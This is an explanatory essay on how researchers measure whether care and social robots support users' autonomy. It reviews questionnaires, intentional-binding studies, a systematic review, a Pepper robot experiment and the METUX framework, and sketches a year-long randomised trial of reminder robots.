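A nine-year-old autistic boy might want to ask his classmates for a turn with the football. He could practise with a robot that sometimes says no, so that he learns what to do when he is refused. The robot would give him fewer hints over a few weeks, and his teacher could note whether he asks at school. He could also practise telling people that he wants to be left alone. If he then says that more often than he asks for a turn, and spends his breaks reading, the lessons may still have worked.

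## How can we tell whether a robot supports autonomy?

It is harder to measure how far a robot leaves someone in charge of their own life than to count how often a boy asks for a turn with the football. When Wilson proposed human autonomy as a design principle in 2022, Wilson acknowledged that the lack of any way to check whether a design had succeeded was a major gap. Wilson speculated that a robot might judge itself from its user's feedback, but such a robot would rate itself highly even when the user was too tired or polite to complain.

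Researchers now have several ways to ask people whether they feel autonomous, but have seldom used them with the people these robots are meant to help. They also know little about what happens after the first few sessions.

### Asking people

Most autonomy questionnaires come from self-determination theory. People rate how far they agree with a few statements, and researchers average the answers.

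Some statements are about how the helper behaved, such as "The tutor listened to how I would like to do things" in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), a study of computer science students and their tutors. Others are about what the person could do, such as "The system let me do things my own way" in *SHRIMP* (2026), a study of software for revising robots' plans. A robot that listened to a person's wishes but didn't act on them could do well on the first statement and badly on the second.

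Some scales also measure frustration of the need for autonomy separately from its satisfaction. A robot that never offers a choice may leave this need unsatisfied without making the person feel pressured.

Most of these scales began in schools, workplaces and psychology laboratories. In 2025, An was still reviewing existing scales to adapt for older people who use AI agents. The draft questions cover whether people can direct the conversation and change the agent's settings and responses to suit them.

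### Timing a key press

Neuroscientists usually study the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects, which is narrower than autonomy. They often measure it without asking people about control, using an effect called intentional binding. When people make something happen, they tend to perceive the action and its effect as closer together in time than they really were.

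*The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation* describes the original procedure. A person watches a clock hand that goes round once every 2.56 seconds. In some trials, they press a key whenever they like and report where the hand was at that moment. In others, they only hear a tone and report when it sounded. Then the researchers make the key press cause the tone, ask for the same reports and add up two shifts:

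binding = how much later the press now seems + how much earlier the tone now seems

If a woman's reported time for the press is 20 milliseconds later than before and her reported time for the tone is 50 milliseconds earlier, her binding is 70 milliseconds. Researchers interpret greater binding as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

One attraction is that people are unlikely to adjust such tiny errors to please a researcher. Linking binding to agency also seemed reasonable because, according to *Beyond the “urge to move”*, binding does not occur when a magnetic pulse to the brain makes the person's finger move.

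More recent work has weakened that link. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* cites experiments that found about as much binding without intended actions as with them. *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* describes a growing body of research in which binding depends on causation rather than intention. If so, the woman's 70 milliseconds may show only that she noticed what caused the tone. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a study of household robots, mentions similar doubts and uses a six-item questionnaire instead.

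Even a perfect measure of binding would cover only a moment of someone's day. A man who has to press "stop" thirty times because his robot keeps nagging might show strong binding every time, even though the robot isn't supporting his autonomy. When the woman with the tremor lets her daughter sort her pills, she gives up agency over that task but keeps her autonomy.

### What 22 studies found

Glawe and colleagues searched five databases for studies of human autonomy or the sense of agency and found 728 results. After they removed duplicates, theoretical papers and papers about the robot's own autonomy, 22 studies from 2011 to early 2024 remained. Ten of these came out in 2023. Fifteen dealt with autonomy and seven with the sense of agency, and none combined the two.

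The studies are hard to compare. Only two used the same questionnaire, and four relied on a single question. One defined autonomy as a child's ability to tutor without outside help, which is closer to independence than to autonomy.

Glawe and colleagues sorted the factors that might matter into five clusters. In none of them did the results point consistently in one direction.

| Cluster | One result | A result that complicates it |
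|---|---|---|
| Contact with robots | Hospitality and tourism staff in China reported more autonomy if their jobs involved service robots | Children felt less autonomous when they tutored a robot than when they tutored a person |
| The robot's communication | Pedestrians felt more agency when a delivery robot displayed its own predicted path | They felt less when it displayed theirs |
| The robot's adaptiveness | Workers linked help as needed with more autonomy than constant help or none | Offering choice alone did nothing for a learning companion |
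| The robot's human likeness | People felt more agency with a human-like robot than with a simple motor | It made no difference whether a human or a robot gave instructions, and people felt most agency with no instructions |
| The user | Help as needed raised autonomy among older workers and women | Younger workers felt more autonomous with no help |

The result about pedestrians is especially relevant to care. Nobody told them to follow the path the robot predicted for them, but they felt pressure to do so. A robot that says "You'll be going for your walk at ten" might have a similar effect on someone who hasn't decided whether to go. If it said "I'll be in the kitchen until ten", it would be describing only its own plans. A living room is very different from a pavement, though, so this would need to be tested in homes.

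The learning companion study is weaker evidence against offering choices than it looks. Participants watched the robot on video and answered a survey about it, so they may have had little reason to care about the choices it offered.

Only six of the 22 studies were about health or care. In three of these, participants watched videos instead of using a robot. They gave interviews in two of the three, as in Coghlan's study of companion robots, and filled in a survey in the other. The remaining three studies involved the children who played the diabetes game, overweight teenagers with a robot exercise companion, and people who tried a robotic arm for disabled or older adults. So none of the care studies measured autonomy in older people using a robot that helps by talking.

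Glawe and colleagues did not grade the quality of the studies, and their search missed at least two relevant ones, which colleagues later pointed out. In one of these, Finnish workers' psychological needs, including autonomy, were more often satisfied in workplaces without robots.

### Does a gentler robot leave people freer?

Glawe and colleagues found no study that had tested how a robot's communication affects autonomy, as opposed to the sense of agency. Designers nevertheless often assume that a robot will feel less controlling if it speaks kindly.

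Seo (2026), a bachelor's student at Delft University of Technology, studied this question in *The Impact of Conversational Delivery Styles on Perceived Autonomy during Collaborative Ideation*. Twenty pairs of students each spent 12 minutes with a Pepper robot thinking of ways to improve campus life. Ten pairs had an assertive robot, which a language model made direct and a little pushy. The other ten had a supportive robot with warm, encouraging words and a slower, quieter voice.

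Both groups rated their satisfaction with their autonomy at about 3.7 out of 5, but frustration was higher with the supportive robot, at 2.43 against 2.03 (p = 0.050). Pairs in both groups came up with about six ideas each.

The recordings suggest why. The robot spoke unprompted after ten seconds of silence, or when its software detected that a pair was struggling. Pairs with the supportive robot talked more slowly and paused more to think, so it kept interrupting them. One student had paused mid-question when the robot said it understood their concern. Others told it they could do that later, or changed the subject to get rid of it.

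Seo concludes that timing matters more than kind wording. That is plausible, but the experiment can't separate their effects, because the robot's style of speech also changed how often it interrupted. The analysis also treats the 40 students as independent, although each pair shared one conversation, so the difference is less certain than the p-value suggests. Researchers could repeat the experiment with a robot that waits until someone addresses it. They should also include older people, since some need longer than ten seconds to answer.

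Tone of voice probably matters in itself. Vrijders, Weinstein and Paulmann (2024) played sentences to adults, parents and young children in three experiments, and listeners felt more pressured by a harsh voice than by a soft one. The experiments used human speech, but designers can easily avoid giving a robot a harsh voice.

People can feel more autonomous without performing better, so a clinic that measures only performance can miss this benefit. In *Autonomy-supportive instructional language does not enhance skill acquisition*, St Germain and colleagues (2025) taught 156 people to stack cups at speed. Those who heard supportive instructions felt more autonomous than those who heard controlling ones, but they learned no better.

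### Six spheres of experience

None of these measures specifies what the person feels free about. For example, someone may love a robot's controls but hate having the robot. In *Designing for Motivation, Engagement and Wellbeing in Digital Experience*, Peters, Calvo and Ryan (2018) proposed METUX (Motivation, Engagement and Thriving in User Experience), a framework with six spheres for distinguishing between such reactions.

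| Sphere | What it covers | A question about a reminder robot |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Deciding to get the technology | Did he want the robot, or did his son insist? |
| Interface | Operating it and talking to it | Can he easily change its voice or make it stop? |
| Task | The particular jobs it does | Does he choose which reminders he gets? |
| Behaviour | The activity those jobs support | Is he willing to take his medicine, with or without the robot? |
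| Life | Everything else he does | Does he still spend his days as he wants? |
| Society | Everyone, including people who don't use it | Do his neighbours lose home visits because robots are cheaper? |

The spheres overlap, as Peters and colleagues acknowledge, but the distinction matters because a technology can satisfy people in one sphere and frustrate them in another. For example, a game may be enjoyable but take too much time from the rest of a player's life. To detect such conflicts, Peters and colleagues wrote a questionnaire about life as a whole, with statements such as "I spend more time on the technology than I feel I should."

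*A Psychological Need-Fulfillment Perspective for Designing Social Robots that Support Well-Being* (Janssen and Schadenberg, 2024) turns the four middle spheres into guidelines for social robots. To support autonomy at the interface, a robot should let people choose its voice and whether to speak or use a tablet, and it should avoid words like "must". In its tasks, it should let people choose what it does and when. For example, a patient might choose to get every medication reminder, or to get one only if a certain number of hours have passed since the last dose. The robot should also explain why a task matters and acknowledge that the task may be unwelcome.

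People should decide the type, difficulty and frequency of the behaviour the robot supports, such as exercise. Designers should also check that, in their lives as a whole, people don't rely on the robot more than they would like and still act on their own values.

These guidelines are sensible, but they come mostly from theory and research in other fields. None of the studies that Glawe and colleagues reviewed explicitly used METUX, and most measured only the interface or the task. Some questions were too vague to show what they measured. For example, a person who agrees that a robot gives them various options and choices may mean its volume settings or how they spend their day.

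Janssen and Schadenberg leave out adoption because they are interested in what happens after people start using a robot. That makes sense for someone who bought the robot out of curiosity. But in care, a relative or an agency often chooses the robot, so leaving out adoption omits the decision that may affect all the others.

They also expect people to take medicine more willingly when a robot explains why it is important and acknowledges their reluctance. This may be true, but the robot supports someone's autonomy just as well if they listen to the explanation and still say no, so the number of people who agree doesn't measure autonomy support.

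### How a good reminder robot could take over someone's mornings

Suppose the neighbour with the failing memory gets a reminder robot. He wanted it and picked its voice. It asks "Now, or in ten minutes?" and goes quiet when he tells it to. He gives it top marks on a questionnaire about the interface, and high marks for the task because he chose which reminders to have.

After six months, he hardly ever misses a pill at home. But he used to spend most mornings at his allotment, and the robot can't go with him. He is afraid of missing his midday pill, so he stays in until he has taken it, and by then he usually feels too tired to go. He hasn't seen the other gardeners since spring.

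A user can agree to every reminder a robot gives him, without being forced to do anything, and still have less say over how he spends his day than he had before. A researcher who asked only about the robot would miss this and report a success.

Without the robot, he might have worried so much about his pills that he gave up the allotment sooner. Or he may accept a few quiet mornings in exchange for help with his pills. Somebody has to ask him whether he misses the allotment. If he does, a watch that buzzes at noon to remind him about his pills may be enough.

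### What the ratings leave out

People rate a robot against what they are used to. A resident who hasn't chosen her own breakfast time for three years may be delighted that a robot lets her choose its name. If she gives it five out of five for autonomy, her score may reflect how little choice she has in the care home more than how well the robot supports her autonomy.

Some experimental evidence suggests that how much control people feel with a robot depends on what they compare it with. *The influence of robot autonomy on sense of control and trust* (2026) reports four experiments with robots that acted on their own, either helpfully or without changing the outcome. In the two experiments that also included random and non-autonomous robots, people felt more in control with the robots that didn't change the outcome. In the other two, they felt more in control with the helpful robots. These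 were laboratory tasks, but someone who has only known rushed or inattentive care also has an unusual basis for comparison.

Politeness can raise scores too. *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis* notes that what people think the researcher expects may influence how they report their own agency. A lonely man who looks forward to a student's visits may not want to tell her that her robot is a nuisance. He may also worry that she will take it away, or that his daughter will see his answers.

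A number also doesn't show the reasons behind it. *Control Without Control* (2026) studied assistive robots that respond to unspoken cues. One person preferred an adaptive robot because it was faster, while another preferred it because it moved more slowly. People could feel in control of a robot that waited while they chewed or talked, even though they gave it no commands. But a few preferred to signal by opening their mouths, because that was clear and direct.

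People can also feel in control of a robot when they aren't. If a man's daughter has secretly disabled his robot's stop command, he may give the robot the highest rating for control until he needs to stop it. A researcher can discover the problem in a minute by asking him to tell the robot to stop.

Testing a robot on convenient volunteers won't solve these problems. The students who sorted pills with Wilson's robot felt much more in control than the people with Parkinson's disease for whom it was designed.

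### A trial that could answer the question

Suppose researchers want to know whether older people keep more control over their lives when they, rather than a nurse, choose a reminder robot's settings. They recruit older people who live at home and would like help remembering things, and randomly assign them to three groups. Each person in the first group gets a robot and chooses its settings. Those in the second get the same robot with settings that a nurse chose, and those in the third get an ordinary alarm and just as many visits from the researchers as the other groups.

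Janssen and Schadenberg point out that comparing robot users with non-users can't show which feature of the robot made the difference. A trial could instead compare three groups: people who choose their robot's settings, people whose robot uses settings a nurse chose, and people who have an alarm instead of a robot. Comparing the two robot groups would show the effect of choosing the settings, and comparing them with the alarm group would show whether either robot is worth the money. Everyone with a robot, including those with the nurse's settings, must still be able to refuse its suggestions and switch it off.

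The trial would have to be much bigger than most in this field. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is

people per group ≈ 16 / *d*²

where *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting, in standard deviations. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. For a difference of 0.4, each group needs 100 people. If a quarter might become impossible to follow up, the researchers should recruit about 133 per group, or 400 in all. With only ten people per group, they could reliably detect nothing smaller than about 1.3 standard deviations, which would be an enormous effect.

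The trial should last a year, because people who like a robot at first may be bored with it three months later. Peters and colleagues suggest taking some measurements at the start and again after three, six and twelve months. The researchers should also visit people three months after removing any robot, because Schulz's nursing-home residents declined after the student visits stopped.

| What to measure | How |
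|---|---|
| Whether the robot does as the person asks | Count requests for less help, more help, something else or no robot, and how many the robot follows |
| Who decides things | Ask who settled yesterday's meals, outings and bedtime |
| Life beyond the robot | Record outings and visitors, and how people manage during a planned weekend without it |
| Feelings | Use separate scales for satisfaction and frustration |
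| Reasons | Ask whether people take their medicine because it matters to them, or to avoid guilt or nagging |
| Health and care | Record missed doses, falls and the hours that relatives spend helping |

The robot can log most requests, but not those it fails to understand. The researchers should therefore ask people every week about times when it didn't do what they wanted. Recording whole conversations is unnecessary and would turn a study of autonomy into surveillance. The interviewers should come from outside the team that built the robot, and they should not know whose settings the robot follows.

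People must be able to leave the study without giving a reason or losing any other care. They should also be able to return the robot and stay in the study, because their experience matters as much as anyone's. Suppose 100 people get a robot and 30 return it. If the other 70 rate it 4.5 out of 5 on average, and the 30 would have rated it 2, leaving out the 30 raises the average from 3.75 to 4.5. Researchers should keep everyone in their original group when they analyse the results, and report how many people returned the robot and when.

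At the end of a trial, researchers could let each person choose between keeping the robot and receiving ordinary home help worth the same amount. People might say they like the robot out of politeness, but they would be less likely to choose it for that reason. People whose dementia makes interviews difficult would need a separate trial that relied more on observation.

The researchers should also decide beforehand how to interpret missed doses. If people who choose their own settings miss more doses, the log and the interviews should help show whether they forgot them or chose to skip them. Only forgotten doses should count against the robot.
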